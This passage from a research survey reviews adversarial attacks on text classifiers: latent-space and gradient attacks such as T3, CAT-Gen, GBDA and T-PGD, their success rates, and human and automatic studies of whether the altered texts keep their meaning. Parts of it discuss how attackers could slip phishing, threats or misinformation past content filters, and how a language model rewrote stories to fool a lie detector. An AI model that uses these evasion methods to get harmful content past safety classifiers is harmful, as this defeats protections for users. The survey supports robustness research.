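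The boxes also missed many harmful prompts. For Llama, a single box contained only 23% of the harmful prompts held back for testing, and splitting it into clusters raised this to 28% at best. Yet Llama was the best of the three classifiers at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, so a classifier can be good at its task without arranging its vectors in a way that lets a proof cover most harmful prompts.

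Kezins and colleagues therefore also fitted smooth probability distributions to the harmful vectors. They calculated that the classifiers would catch 90% of vectors drawn from the distribution for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's figure to 100%, but then only 63% of the prompts it flagged in the test set were harmful. These catch rates are for random draws, but an attacker would choose prompts that the classifier misses.

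When the proof fails for a box, the calculation gives a vector that the classifier would mislabel, but no matching prompt. Kezins and colleagues consider it "fundamentally impossible" to turn that vector back into the corresponding text. A trained decoder could produce some text from it, but that text might have a very different vector. There may be no prompt that produces the original vector, so a failed proof doesn't by itself show that an attacker can write one.

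## Attacks that shift a hidden vector and decode it into text

A latent-space attack encodes a text $x$ as a vector $z=E(x)$, decodes a shifted copy as $x'=D(z+\delta)$ and submits $x'$ to the classifier $f$. If the label doesn't change, the attacker tries another shift. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, look for the shortest shift that works:

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(D(z+\delta))\ne f(x).$$

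This formula doesn't include the correct label, so the attack relies on a short shift to preserve it. That requires an encoder that puts sentences with the same meaning close together and a decoder that turns every nearby point into a faithful sentence.

### Choosing a word has no gradient

At each position, the decoder scores every word in its vocabulary and outputs the one with the highest score. Suppose "film" scores 2.0 and "movie" 1.0. If a small shift changes the scores to 1.9 and 1.1, the decoder still outputs "film". The classifier's loss stays the same until the two scores cross, and then it jumps. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the attacker can't use it to choose which way to shift the vector.

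One solution is to try many random shifts and use no gradient at all. Another is to replace the choice of a word with a softmax. If word $j$ has score $a_j$, its weight is

$$w_j=\frac{\exp(a_j/T)}{\sum_k\exp(a_k/T)},$$

where $T$ is called the temperature. The classifier receives the weighted average of the word embeddings, much like the mixtures of synonyms in ASCC training. At $T=1$, the mixture is 73% "film" and 27% "movie", and it changes smoothly with the shift.

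No text produces such a mixture, so the mixture may fool the classifier when the word that the decoder finally writes does not. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 makes the mixture 99.995% "film", but the weights then respond about 430 times less to a small change in score. Attackers have to balance these two problems. Many also use a version called the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores before the softmax so that lower-scoring words sometimes dominate the mixture.

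Attackers can also compute the gradient without the decoder. They take it from a classifier that reads the shifted vectors directly, and separately decode the vectors into text.

### Random search around a sentence

Zhao and colleagues used random search. They trained an autoencoder (an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce their input) on the 570,000 sentence pairs of SNLI. They also trained a generator to turn 100 random numbers into codes for the decoder, and a second network to turn codes back into numbers. The attack shifts these 100 numbers because most combinations of them should decode to a plausible sentence.

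The attack decodes 100 random shifts within a small radius and submits the sentences to the classifier. If none changes the prediction, it widens the radius by 0.01 and tries another 100. It needs only the predicted labels, but reaching a distance of 0.26 would take 26 rounds, or 2,600 queries. A version that starts with a wide radius and narrows it was about four times faster.

The researchers attacked three classifiers that judge how one sentence relates to another, changing only the second sentence. They also asked people about 20 sentence pairs for each of the two better classifiers and got four answers to each question.

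| Classifier | Accuracy | Average length of the shift | Judged grammatical | Judged similar to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged embeddings | 62.0% | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |
| LSTM | 69.6% | 0.14 | 86% | 81% |
| TreeLSTM | 89.0% | 0.26 | 78% | 58% |

Fooling the best classifier required the largest shifts, which produced the sentences least like the originals. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man grilling and the second, "The man is walking his dog", contradicts it. The LSTM changed its answer when the second sentence became "The person is walking a dog", but the TreeLSTM did so only when it became "A man is winning a race". That sentence probably still contradicts the first one, so the TreeLSTM made a real error, but it is clearly not a rewording of the original second sentence.

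Zhao and colleagues suggest using the length of the shift to compare classifiers when there is no labelled data. This works only if long shifts do not change the correct label. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that long shifts sometimes produced examples that seemed to belong to another class.

### Adding a decoded sentence to a review

*T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) uses gradients and gives the decoder more grammatical information. Its encoder takes a sentence and its dependency tree, which records which word depends on which. The decoder fills the same tree with new words, so the new sentence keeps the original's grammatical structure.

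Let $Z_i$ be the classifier's score for label $i$ on the altered text, and let $t$ be the label the attacker wants. T3 minimises

$$\|\delta\|+c\,\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z_i-Z_t,\;-\kappa\Big).$$

The second term falls until label $t$ leads by $\kappa$, and $c$ weights this term against keeping the shift short. During the search, the decoder uses a softmax with a falling temperature, but it goes back to picking single words for the final text.

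T3 takes one sentence from the review, shifts its hidden vector, decodes the result into text, and puts the new sentence in front of the unchanged review. One angry restaurant review contains the sentence "I kept expecting to see donkeys and chickens walking around." Adding a copy of that sentence to the start of the review, with "donkeys" replaced by "chickens", changed the prediction from most negative to most positive.

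On Yelp reviews with one to five stars, the goal was to change low ratings to five stars and high ratings to one. T3 succeeded against BERT 99.0% of the time. Seq2Sick, a gradient attack without the tree autoencoder, succeeded 97.4% of the time when it was likewise limited to editing an added sentence. Most of T3's success therefore seems to come from adding a sentence written against the classifier under attack. The autoencoder mattered more when the researchers wrote the texts against a different network and then tested them on BERT. T3's texts succeeded 49.9% of the time, compared with 21.8% for Seq2Sick's.

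They also compared shifting a single vector for the whole sentence with shifting a separate vector for each word. BERT's accuracy fell from 70.3% on unaltered reviews to 36.3% with the sentence vector and 0.7% with the word vectors. But people who compared the quality of the texts chose those from the sentence vector 66% of the time. A single vector gives the attacker less control over individual words, and the decoder can keep the sentence more natural.

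People labelled 95% of the original reviews correctly and 82% of the altered ones, so their error rate rose from 5% to 18%. Wang and colleagues still conclude that the added sentence barely affects readers. They think the longer text and noise in combining the answers may explain part of the rise, but it is large given that these readers could still read the whole original review.

### Changing the product and keeping the opinion

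*CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) aims to keep decoded sentences close to the originals. In the paper's example of how far they could drift, the attack of Zhao and colleagues turned "two friends waiting for a family together" into "the two workers are married". (The teams behind *CAT-Gen*, T3 and the fast gradient projection method are all different.)

CAT-Gen changes one property of the text that shouldn't affect its label, such as the product category in Amazon reviews. The decoder receives one vector for the review and another for the category. The researchers first train the decoder to copy reviews, then use a category classifier to teach it to write the same review for another kind of product. To attack a sentiment classifier, they decode the review for each of the nine other categories and keep the version with the highest loss. The attack therefore tries nine large changes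 in fixed directions, whereas other latent-space attacks take many small steps.

In one positive review of a knife, the reviewer writes that they "only switched because i got tired of the same old knife". The phone version praises a case but contains the phrase "only problem because i got tired of the same old kindle", and the classifier labelled it negative. The rest of the review is still positive, but the word "problem" introduces a complaint.

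CAT-Gen examples fooled retrained models more often than TextFooler examples did. A convolutional classifier retrained from scratch correctly labelled 84.7% of the TextFooler examples that had fooled it before, but only 49.3% of the CAT-Gen ones. The figures for a recurrent network were 85.6% and 51.5%.

Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their attack finds more meaningful weaknesses. They could be right, since the two networks may both link certain products with certain opinions. However, changing the sentiment of a review would have the same effect, because any accurate classifier would then give it a new label. Wang and colleagues assumed that the correct label stays the same and didn't ask readers, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

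### Training an autoencoder to fool a classifier

The attacks described so far search for a new shift for each text. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) instead train the autoencoder to make the changes. They connect it to a fixed classifier through a Gumbel-softmax and reward it for copying the review while lowering the probability of the correct label. After training, it rewrites a review in one pass without querying the classifier. This took 0.03 seconds per review, compared with 0.3 for HotFlip and 1 for TextFooler, though the attacker must first train the autoencoder.

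The first version of the attack learned to work almost only on negative reviews. On short Yelp reviews, it lowered an LSTM classifier's accuracy to 28.4% on negative reviews but left it at 99.8% on positive ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that writing positive words for every input was the easiest way to meet the objective. They then balanced the attack across the two labels and had two annotators judge a small sample of the texts.

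The table gives the results for this version and three later ones, which drop the balancing and add other constraints one at a time. The researchers tuned all four to leave the classifier about 75% accurate.

| Version | Original sentiment kept | Annotators can't tell | Sentiment changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 12% | 80% | 8% |
| Aims for a narrow win | 46% | 44% | 10% |
| Also uses counter-fitted embeddings | 64% | 28% | 8% |
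| Also copies most words | 68% | 30% | 2% |

The balanced version mostly produced texts without a recognisable opinion. A classifier must still label these texts, so many of them count as errors in an automatic success rate.

The second version aims for a result such as 60% positive instead of 100%, which removes the incentive to reverse the opinion completely. The third uses embeddings that keep antonyms apart. The last version copies the original text except for a few words that most affect the classifier's output, and the decoder rewrites only those. In one text, it replaced only "avoid" with "canceling".

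The changes that preserved the label also made the attack more like an ordinary word swap. Readers in a crowd study found that the attack kept the sentiment better than TextFooler or HotFlip did, but that TextFooler's texts were more natural and closer to the originals. The attack was also weak against a classifier it hadn't trained on, lowering BERT's accuracy only from 97.0% to 92.6%.

### News articles, and a decoder that changes the story

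In *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024) again decode the whole text from a shifted vector. They call their method the first white-box attack on latent representations of text, but T3 had already done this in 2019.

They attack an LSTM that sorts AG News articles into four topics with 90% accuracy. The encoder is a BERT model that turns each article into 512 numbers, and the decoder is a two-layer LSTM. The researchers train both to reproduce the article, together with a small classifier that predicts the topic from the 512 numbers. The attack then takes a single gradient step,

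$$z^*=z+0.05\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_zJ),$$

and decodes $z^*$. Every number moves by 0.05, so the whole shift has a length of $0.05\sqrt{512}\approx1.13$. The gradient has to pass through the decoder's choice of words, and Sooksatra and colleagues don't explain how they get around that obstacle.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that moved an article from its original topic to each of the others. The last column gives their sum.

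| Original topic | To World | To Sport | To Business | To Sci/Tech | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | – | 2.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 15.2 |
| Sport | 27.7 | – | 0 | 0.7 | 28.4 |
| Business | 9.8 | 0.7 | – | 14.9 | 25.4 |
| Sci/Tech | 14.5 | 0.3 | 18.2 | – | 33.0 |

Science and technology articles were the easiest to move, and world news the hardest. Almost no attack moved an article into sport, perhaps because sports reports have a distinctive vocabulary.

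These numbers are weak evidence about altered news articles, because the decoder can't reproduce the articles even before any attack. The encoder and decoder turned a report that US cyclists won three medals at the Athens Olympics into a story about a cricket match between India and Australia. A report about a massacre of refugees and Burundi's call for sanctions became one about Israeli troops in Gaza.

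Both reconstructions keep the original's topic but change the story. The training encourages this because it directly rewards the encoder for storing the topic. The attack accepts any reconstruction that the target classifier gives the same topic as the original. An attacker trying to get the cycling story past a filter would end up sending a different story.

The topic of the decoded text can also be unclear. One article whose label changed from "Sci/Tech" to "World" is a jumble about an education department, a government research programme and voting machines, and either label seems about as good as the other. Without readers' judgements, the table doesn't show which label changes are classifier errors and which come from ambiguous texts like this one.

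### Optimising a table of word probabilities

Attackers can avoid training a new decoder by using a pre-trained language model to turn vectors into words or to keep the text fluent. Simpler methods had not worked well. Replacing every shifted embedding with the nearest word produces odd sentences, so *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) describes an attack that changes only the word with the largest shift. In one example, replacing "this" with "that" changed the prediction from negative to positive. The attack worked with the paper's own training method but hardly ever with the embedding shifts of Miyato and colleagues.

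Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, don't encode the sentence at all. Their attack, GBDA, optimises a table $\Theta$ with one row per position in the text and one column per token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns each row into probabilities. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, a text of 39 tokens needs about 1.2 million entries. Writing $\tilde\pi$ for the mixtures that a Gumbel-softmax draws from the table, the attack minimises

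$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\tilde\pi)+\lambda_1\,N(\tilde\pi)+\lambda_2\,\rho(x,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ falls to zero once the classifier is wrong by a set margin, $N$ is large when a language model assigns the text low probability, and $\rho$ is large when the text's contextual embeddings are far from those of the original. The two weights set how much fluency and similarity count.

The finished table describes a family of adversarial texts, and the attacker draws texts from it until one fools the classifier. Repeated drawing also deals with the gap between mixtures and real words, because a failed draw requires only another query.

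GBDA, with full access to BERT, cut the model's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB. BERT-ATTACK left accuracy at 10.6% on AG News, so gradients seemed to give a clear advantage at the time. Attackers without access to the target can draw texts from a table optimised against their own model, but this version did much worse in a later comparison on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences. It fooled BERT 57.2% of the time, and its texts had an average similarity to the originals of only 0.64 on an automatic measure.

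### Small steps that add up to a new word

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran that comparison in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* to test their own attack, T-PGD. They assume that the attacker sees only the target's predicted labels but has a local BERT trained on a similar task.

T-PGD shifts the token embeddings of the local BERT with the same PGD steps that defenders use in embedding-space training. The shifted embeddings pass through the first seven to eleven layers, depending on the dataset. The attack then uses the resulting hidden states twice:

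- The remaining layers predict a label, which gives the loss and the gradient for the next step.
- BERT's masked-language-model head, the output layer that fills in masked words during pre-training, turns each hidden state into a token.

T-PGD does not backpropagate through the choice of a token, so it needs no softmax mixture. The hidden states passed to the decoding head also already encode the context, which helps it produce words that fit the sentence.

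A single small step usually leaves the decoded text unchanged, so T-PGD takes the next step from the shifted vector rather than from the nearest word's vector. Suppose the head switches to a new word at a distance of 0.9, and each step covers 0.25 in that direction. The text changes on the fourth step, but it would never change if the attack returned to the original word after each step.

The attack keeps the text close to the original in three other ways. Its loss includes a reconstruction term, which penalises shifts that make the original words harder to recover. It submits a new text only if that text is more similar to the original than any it has already submitted. It also rejects texts that contain antonyms of the original words. The attack starts by masking one random word to vary the search.

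The researchers attacked 1,000 SST-2 sentences that BERT had classified correctly, and repeated the attack without the gradient and without the reconstruction term.

| Version | Attack success rate | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Full T-PGD | 97.00% | 0.92 |
| Random shifts | 47.48% | 0.79 |
| No reconstruction term | 100% | 0.79 |

The gradient doubled the success rate and produced more similar texts, but random shifts still fooled BERT on nearly half of the sentences. The attack tries many texts per sentence, so even a fairly stable classifier will fail sometimes. If one random rewording in ten fooled it, at least one of six independent attempts would succeed about 47% of the time. Any success rate for a latent-space attack therefore needs a random-shift control, and Sooksatra and colleagues don't report one for their rates of 15% to 33%.

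A perfect success rate can be a bad sign, as the last row shows. Without the reconstruction term, the attack fooled BERT every time, but its texts were less similar to the originals and had more than twice as many added grammatical errors. Some of the extra success probably came from damaging the sentences.

The local model doesn't have to be trained on the same data as the target. The success rate was 93.3% with a local model trained on IMDB and 96.4% with one trained on Amazon reviews. The main drawback was the number of queries. Against XLNet, another pre-trained model, T-PGD needed 211 queries per sentence, while BERT-ATTACK needed 67. Limiting the number of steps reduced T-PGD's queries to 90 and its success rate to 89%.

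### What readers made of the T-PGD texts

Yuan and colleagues also asked three judges to label 300 texts without knowing each text's source. The judges rated grammar and fluency from 1 to 5.

| Source of the text | Original label recovered | Grammar and fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered SST-2 sentences | 92% | 4.63 |
| T-PGD | 68% | 3.52 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 48% | 3.41 |

SST-2 has two labels, so random guessing would be right half the time. The judges did no better than that on the BERT-ATTACK texts. They did better on the T-PGD texts, but still missed the original label on about a third of them, compared with 8% of the unaltered sentences.

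If the judges' results held for all the attacked sentences, T-PGD would have fooled BERT while keeping the original label recognisable on about $0.97\times0.68=66\%$ of them. The same calculation gives 43% for BERT-ATTACK, which fooled BERT 90.4% of the time. Both estimates are rough because each rests on 100 texts and the judges sometimes mislabelled even unaltered sentences. The judges may also have guessed some labels correctly, which would make the true shares lower.

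T-PGD still does much better, which fits the similarity scores of 0.92 and 0.81. But 0.92 sounds much more reassuring than it should, given the one-in-three chance that a reader will miss the original label. Wider studies of altered texts find the same problem with other attacks.

### How much of the text these attacks change

Most of these attacks use only part of the freedom that decoding gives them.

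| Attack | What it shifts | What can change in the text | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | A vector for the sentence | The whole sentence | Labels |
| T3 | Vectors for one sentence or its words | An added sentence; the original stays | Weights |
| CAT-Gen | A vector for the product category | The whole review | Scores |
| Xu and colleagues, final version | Nothing per text; trains the autoencoder | A few selected words | Weights, during training only |
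| Sooksatra and colleagues | A vector for the article | The whole article | Weights |
| GBDA | A table of word probabilities | Any token, but not the length | Weights, or labels with a local model |
| T-PGD | Token embeddings | Any token, but not the length | Labels, with a local model |

GBDA and T-PGD have some of the highest success rates, but they only replace tokens. Against XLNet on SST-2, T-PGD changed 14.8% of the words, or two or three in a sentence of average length. The resulting texts are much closer to TextFooler's output than to full paraphrases. A defence against word swaps may cover some of them, depending on which words the attack picks.

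The evidence is weaker for attacks that rewrite the whole sentence. Zhao and colleagues asked people to judge grammar and similarity but not the correct label, and the experiments on CAT-Gen and the AG News attack relied on automatic measures. So none of these experiments shows that an attack can reliably rewrite a whole sentence, keep its label and fool a classifier.

### Diffusion models and newer autoencoders

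A diffusion model learns to turn noise into data by removing a little noise at a time. A 2024 attack by Qiu and colleagues (not the Qiu team that extended FreeLB) uses a diffusion model on text embeddings. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. The attacker trains the diffusion model together with a substitute classifier. One part of the training objective rewards embeddings that decode to text similar in meaning to the original, and the other rewards errors by the substitute. The attacker then tries the decoded texts on the real target, which was not used in training.

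According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, the attack paper's abstract reports success against text classifiers but gives no success rate, so this attack can't be compared with the others. Their survey covers fifty papers but includes only four diffusion attacks on text, and the other three target language models. They call work on text classifiers "essentially uncultivated" and say nobody has published a modern follow-up that applies diffusion directly to tokens. Their survey deals mainly with diffusion, so other latent-space attacks on classifiers from 2025 or 2026 may exist.

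The closest recent example, *SPARTA* (2025), attacks segmentation models rather than text classifiers. These models mark the part of an image that a written instruction refers to. The attack paraphrases the instruction in the latent space of SONAR, a text autoencoder. *SPARTA* found that two older autoencoders, DeCap and GVAE, reconstruct text poorly, while SONAR reconstructs it reasonably well and keeps texts with similar meanings close together. The paper also notes that SONAR's remaining weaknesses may limit the attack.

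If an attack on a text classifier used an autoencoder like SONAR, the autoencoder should at least preserve the sentence's meaning before the vector is shifted, avoiding errors such as changing cycling to cricket. A small shift could still change the meaning, because accurate reconstruction of unshifted vectors doesn't guarantee that nearby vectors will decode to faithful sentences. The older success rates don't show how well such an attack would work, because they come from weaker decoders and from classifiers of the BERT generation or earlier.

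## Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

An attack breaks a classifier only if the correct label stays the same. Otherwise the classifier's new answer may be right. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes a short review that calls a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". When TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", BERT's answer changed from negative (83.9%) to positive (99.8%). But "just memorable" barely criticises the film, so the correct label may have changed too.

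An attack success rate counts every changed prediction, including changes like this one. The correction is the same multiplication as in the estimate for T-PGD:

$$\text{valid success}=\text{attack success rate}\times\text{share of the successful texts that keep their label}.$$

Suppose an attack changes the prediction on 90 of 100 texts, and 60% of those 90 keep their true label. The valid success rate is then $0.9\times0.6=54\%$. If the 60% is estimated from readers' judgements of only 100 texts, sampling error alone means the valid success rate could be between about 45% and 63%.

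The correction also changes what accuracy under attack means. In this example, the classifier's measured accuracy under attack is 10%, but the evidence shows only that its robust accuracy is at most 46%. The 10% figure would be an upper bound only if all 90 changed predictions were errors. Robust accuracy could still be below 46%, because the attack stops at the first text that changes the prediction and might have found a valid one if it had continued.

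### What readers accept

Jin and colleagues say their TextFooler attack preserves a text's meaning, its grammar and the label people would give it. Morris and colleagues tested this with paid online raters. For each attack and dataset, they showed raters 100 altered texts that had fooled a classifier, each beside its original, and collected ten ratings per text. Raters scored the statement that the changes preserve the meaning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those from Alzantot's attack averaged 2.70, both below 4 ("agree").

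The researchers then used further ratings to find how similar the texts must be for people to agree, on average, that the meaning is kept. They arrived at a minimum similarity of 0.9 between the embeddings of swapped words and 0.98 between the vectors of whole texts. Their starting version of TextFooler had accepted word pairs with a similarity as low as 0.5, a looser limit than the 0.7 in the original TextFooler paper. They also added a grammar checker and reran the attack on BERT.

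| Dataset | Success, original limits | Success, stricter limits | Meaning score, original | Meaning score, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| One-sentence film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in attack success. Without it, the success rate on the three review datasets rose back to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar checker added about one percentage point at most. Using Alzantot's better search method under the same strict limits didn't help much. It succeeded on 12.0% of the one-sentence reviews and needed over 160 times as many queries.

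Some of the remaining successes are clear errors by BERT. It labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but switched to positive when "films" replaced "film". The strict limits also exclude some good swaps, so 5 to 15% is better read as a minimum for how often valid swaps can make BERT misclassify a text.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, showed raters 100 individual word swaps per attack, each with its surrounding words. Raters used a seven-point scale to say how much they agreed that the swap kept the meaning. The average rating was above "somewhat agree" for 24% of TextFooler's swaps, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-ATTACK's and 3% of BAE's.

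Most attacks change several words. If $q$ is the chance that raters accept one swap, and $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words, the share in which every swap is acceptable is roughly

$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^i.$$

If each swap independently passes with probability $q=0.24$, a text with three swaps passes 1.4% of the time. Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and about 1% of BAE's are valid.

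Nobody rated whole texts to check those estimates, and the formula treats swaps as independent. If good swaps cluster in the same texts, more texts would pass. If every text had only good swaps or only bad ones, the TextFooler figure would be about 24%. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is too high, because readers become stricter when they see several changes together.

In the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 film and service reviews, each either original or altered by one of nine attacks. They asked participants to label the reviews. Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time and without the originals for comparison.

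| Source of the text | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer had altered it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

The texts from CLARE and BAE raised less suspicion than those from the other attacks in the table, but readers identified the original label only slightly more often than they would have by guessing. A new word can fit the sentence perfectly and still reverse its meaning. A defence may therefore be stronger than its accuracy under these two attacks suggests.

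The 71.9% is not exactly the share of texts that kept their label, since readers also mislabel unaltered reviews and sometimes guess right. If every text that lost its label now reads as the opposite opinion, and readers make their usual 11% of mistakes, about 78% of the texts kept their label. If the texts that lost their label are so vague that readers just guess, only about 56% kept it. The survey covered only sentiment and texts of up to 50 words. It also included more heavily altered texts than attacks usually produce. Heavier alteration makes readers more suspicious, but the number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether they gave the right label.

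TextFooler scores 4% in one study and 86% in another because the first estimates how many texts keep their exact meaning and the second measures how many keep their label. In one lukewarm film review, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens", which is a bad synonym but leaves the reviewer's opinion of the film the same. The label is what matters for a sentiment classifier, so the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues is the better guide to how many breaks are real. Exact meaning matters more in fact-checking, where a single word can make a claim true.

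Few of the attacks that decode text from shifted vectors have comparable evidence. T-PGD is one that does, and its judges gave 68% of the altered texts their original label.

### Automatic checks and their errors

Human ratings cost money and can't be collected while an attack is running, so attacks rely on automatic checks. The most common check uses a sentence encoder to turn the original and altered texts into vectors, and requires a high cosine similarity between them.

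A similarity threshold can accept a word change that reverses a sentence's meaning. Suppose an encoder adds up one vector per word, and all the vectors have the same length and are at right angles to one another. "The film starts slowly but its ending is really moving" has ten different words. Replacing "moving" with either "touching" or "dull" leaves the other nine unchanged, so the cosine similarity to the original is 0.90 in both cases. Both versions pass a typical threshold of 0.85.

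Real encoders take context into account, but Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found similar behaviour. They took the positions TextFooler had changed in AG News articles and filled them with synonyms, antonyms or random words. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms on TextFooler's encoder. Even with up to ten random common words swapped in, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or more.

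Counter-fitted word embeddings separate antonyms from synonyms almost perfectly, but they are poor at identifying which sense of a word the text uses. PWWS, which doesn't check its swaps against these embeddings, is also poor at this. It takes synonyms from WordNet, which lists "urge" as a synonym for "recommend", even though "urge" doesn't fit in "I highly recommend it". When Chiang and Lee sorted 26,600 PWWS swaps with an automatic word-sense tool, only 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense.

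Grammar checkers miss many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 articles in which the checker LanguageTool found no mistakes and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per article to a wrong form. LanguageTool then found 0.97 errors per article. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people reported new grammar errors in 40.6% of altered texts, while LanguageTool found errors in 17.7%. Morris and colleagues required the texts from their stricter version of TextFooler to pass LanguageTool, so those texts are probably less grammatical than the researchers report.

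Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. It catches garbled sentences but not fluent ones with the opposite meaning. Despite these problems, *Q-FAKER* (2025), an attack on spam, toxicity and disinformation filters, measures quality by encoder similarity, perplexity and the number of added grammar errors.

Researchers now often use a large language model to judge whether two texts have the same meaning. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a model agreed with two annotators on 150 examples about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.68 and 0.64 with the two annotators, who scored 0.63 with each other. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports 94% agreement on ordinary paraphrases, but the judge marked only five of 2,400 as failures,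 so that setting is easy.

Judges do worse on texts written to fool a model. *SPARTA* labelled 310 pairs of original and altered instructions by hand and found that its judge accepted too many bad paraphrases. Most of the judge's errors were on pairs it had given the top score, so raising the pass mark can't remove them.

*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic judgements with those of two experts on 400 rewrites of false claims. Going by the published error rates, the experts accepted 45% of the rewrites. An automatic judgement of each whole claim accepted 69.5%, while splitting the claims into separate facts and checking each one accepted 52.5%. Valid success rates are therefore likely to be too high when they rest on an automatic judge that has not been checked against human judgements.

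Human raters also need careful instructions. In a first trial by Hauser and colleagues, many raters said that swapping "good" for "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the sentence. Morris and colleagues warn that raters tend to call two texts "similar" if they share most of their words, which may explain why earlier, smaller studies were more favourable to the attacks.

### What a real attacker needs

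An attacker needs only one valid text. Suppose only 4% of the texts that fool a filter keep their exact meaning, the low estimate for TextFooler. If an attacker generates 20 such texts for one message, and each has the same independent chance of being valid, at least one is usable with probability $1-0.96^{20}=56\%$. The attacker can read all 20 in a few minutes. The chances won't be fully independent, since some messages may have no usable version, but a low average validity is clearly not much protection against an attacker who can choose from many texts.

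The wording may not need to be natural either. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether small or unnoticeable changes are what matters for security. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download an illegally copied document. They know it has been altered to get past a filter, and they don't mind as long as they can read it. A moderation filter has also failed if a threat gets through and its target understands it, however strange the phrasing.

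Dyrmishi and colleagues answer that many attackers have to convince a reader. A phishing email full of odd vocabulary may get past the filter and then fool nobody, and hate speech that readers don't recognise as hateful has lost its purpose. I think both sides are right about different attackers, and the valid-success correction can work for both if "valid" means that the harmful content survives. Phishing and fake news would then also have to read naturally. The AG News attack that turned a cycling report into a story about cricket fails even without the naturalness requirement.

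### Language models as rewriters

The older findings still hold for attacks that swap words. GPT-4o rated the texts from a new attack of this kind, described in *LBA* (2026), better than those from four rival attacks, but only 38% of its one-sentence film reviews were fluent. Results can also be much worse than in the older studies. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a manual check of altered short factual claims, in which 7% kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Of these texts, 96% targeted a classifier with adversarial training. Attacks may move a text further from the original when the classifier is harder to fool, as happened with the strongest classifier in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

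Large language models write much more fluently. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) tested rewrites meant to evade detectors of AI-written text, and three annotators found at least 92% of 300 pairs fluent and faithful to the topic. The older figures on suspicious wording probably don't apply to such rewrites, but a rewrite can stay on topic and still change the meaning.

Cen and colleagues measured the difference on claims that the evidence refutes. One claim dates the 2007 film *Reign Over Me* to 2010. GPT-4.1's rewrite kept the false date and still caused the fact-checking model to misclassify the claim. Mistral-7B's rewrite gave the correct year, so it was correct to no longer refute that part, but the usual success rate still counts this as a successful attack. Instructions to remove or weaken details inflated the rate most, with nominal success at 78.40% (294 of the 375 claims attacked) and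 valid success at 0.27% (one claim).

A language model can also fool a classifier while keeping a text's content. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.3 and human volunteers rewrote personal stories to fool a lie detector based on ModernBERT. Each had up to ten attempts and saw the detector's confidence after every one. A separate group of 349 people judged whether the rewrites still followed from a short summary of the original. The human rewrites did worse than the originals on this test, so the researchers dropped the 70 lowest-rated of 293. Llama's rewrites did no worse than the originals, and the researchers dropped none of them.

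Llama made 90.6% of the invented stories pass as true. A three-sentence summary is a loose check on meaning, since details can change without contradicting it, but an invented story remains invented after rewording, so its label is probably still correct. Llama made only 4.2% of true stories look false, whereas people managed about 52% in both directions. Pfründer and colleagues conclude that the model makes generic changes that the detector associates with truth. The 90.6% success rate therefore reflects a bias in this detector more than skill at finding weak points, and it could be far lower against a classifier without that bias.

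## Defended classifiers tested against decoded text

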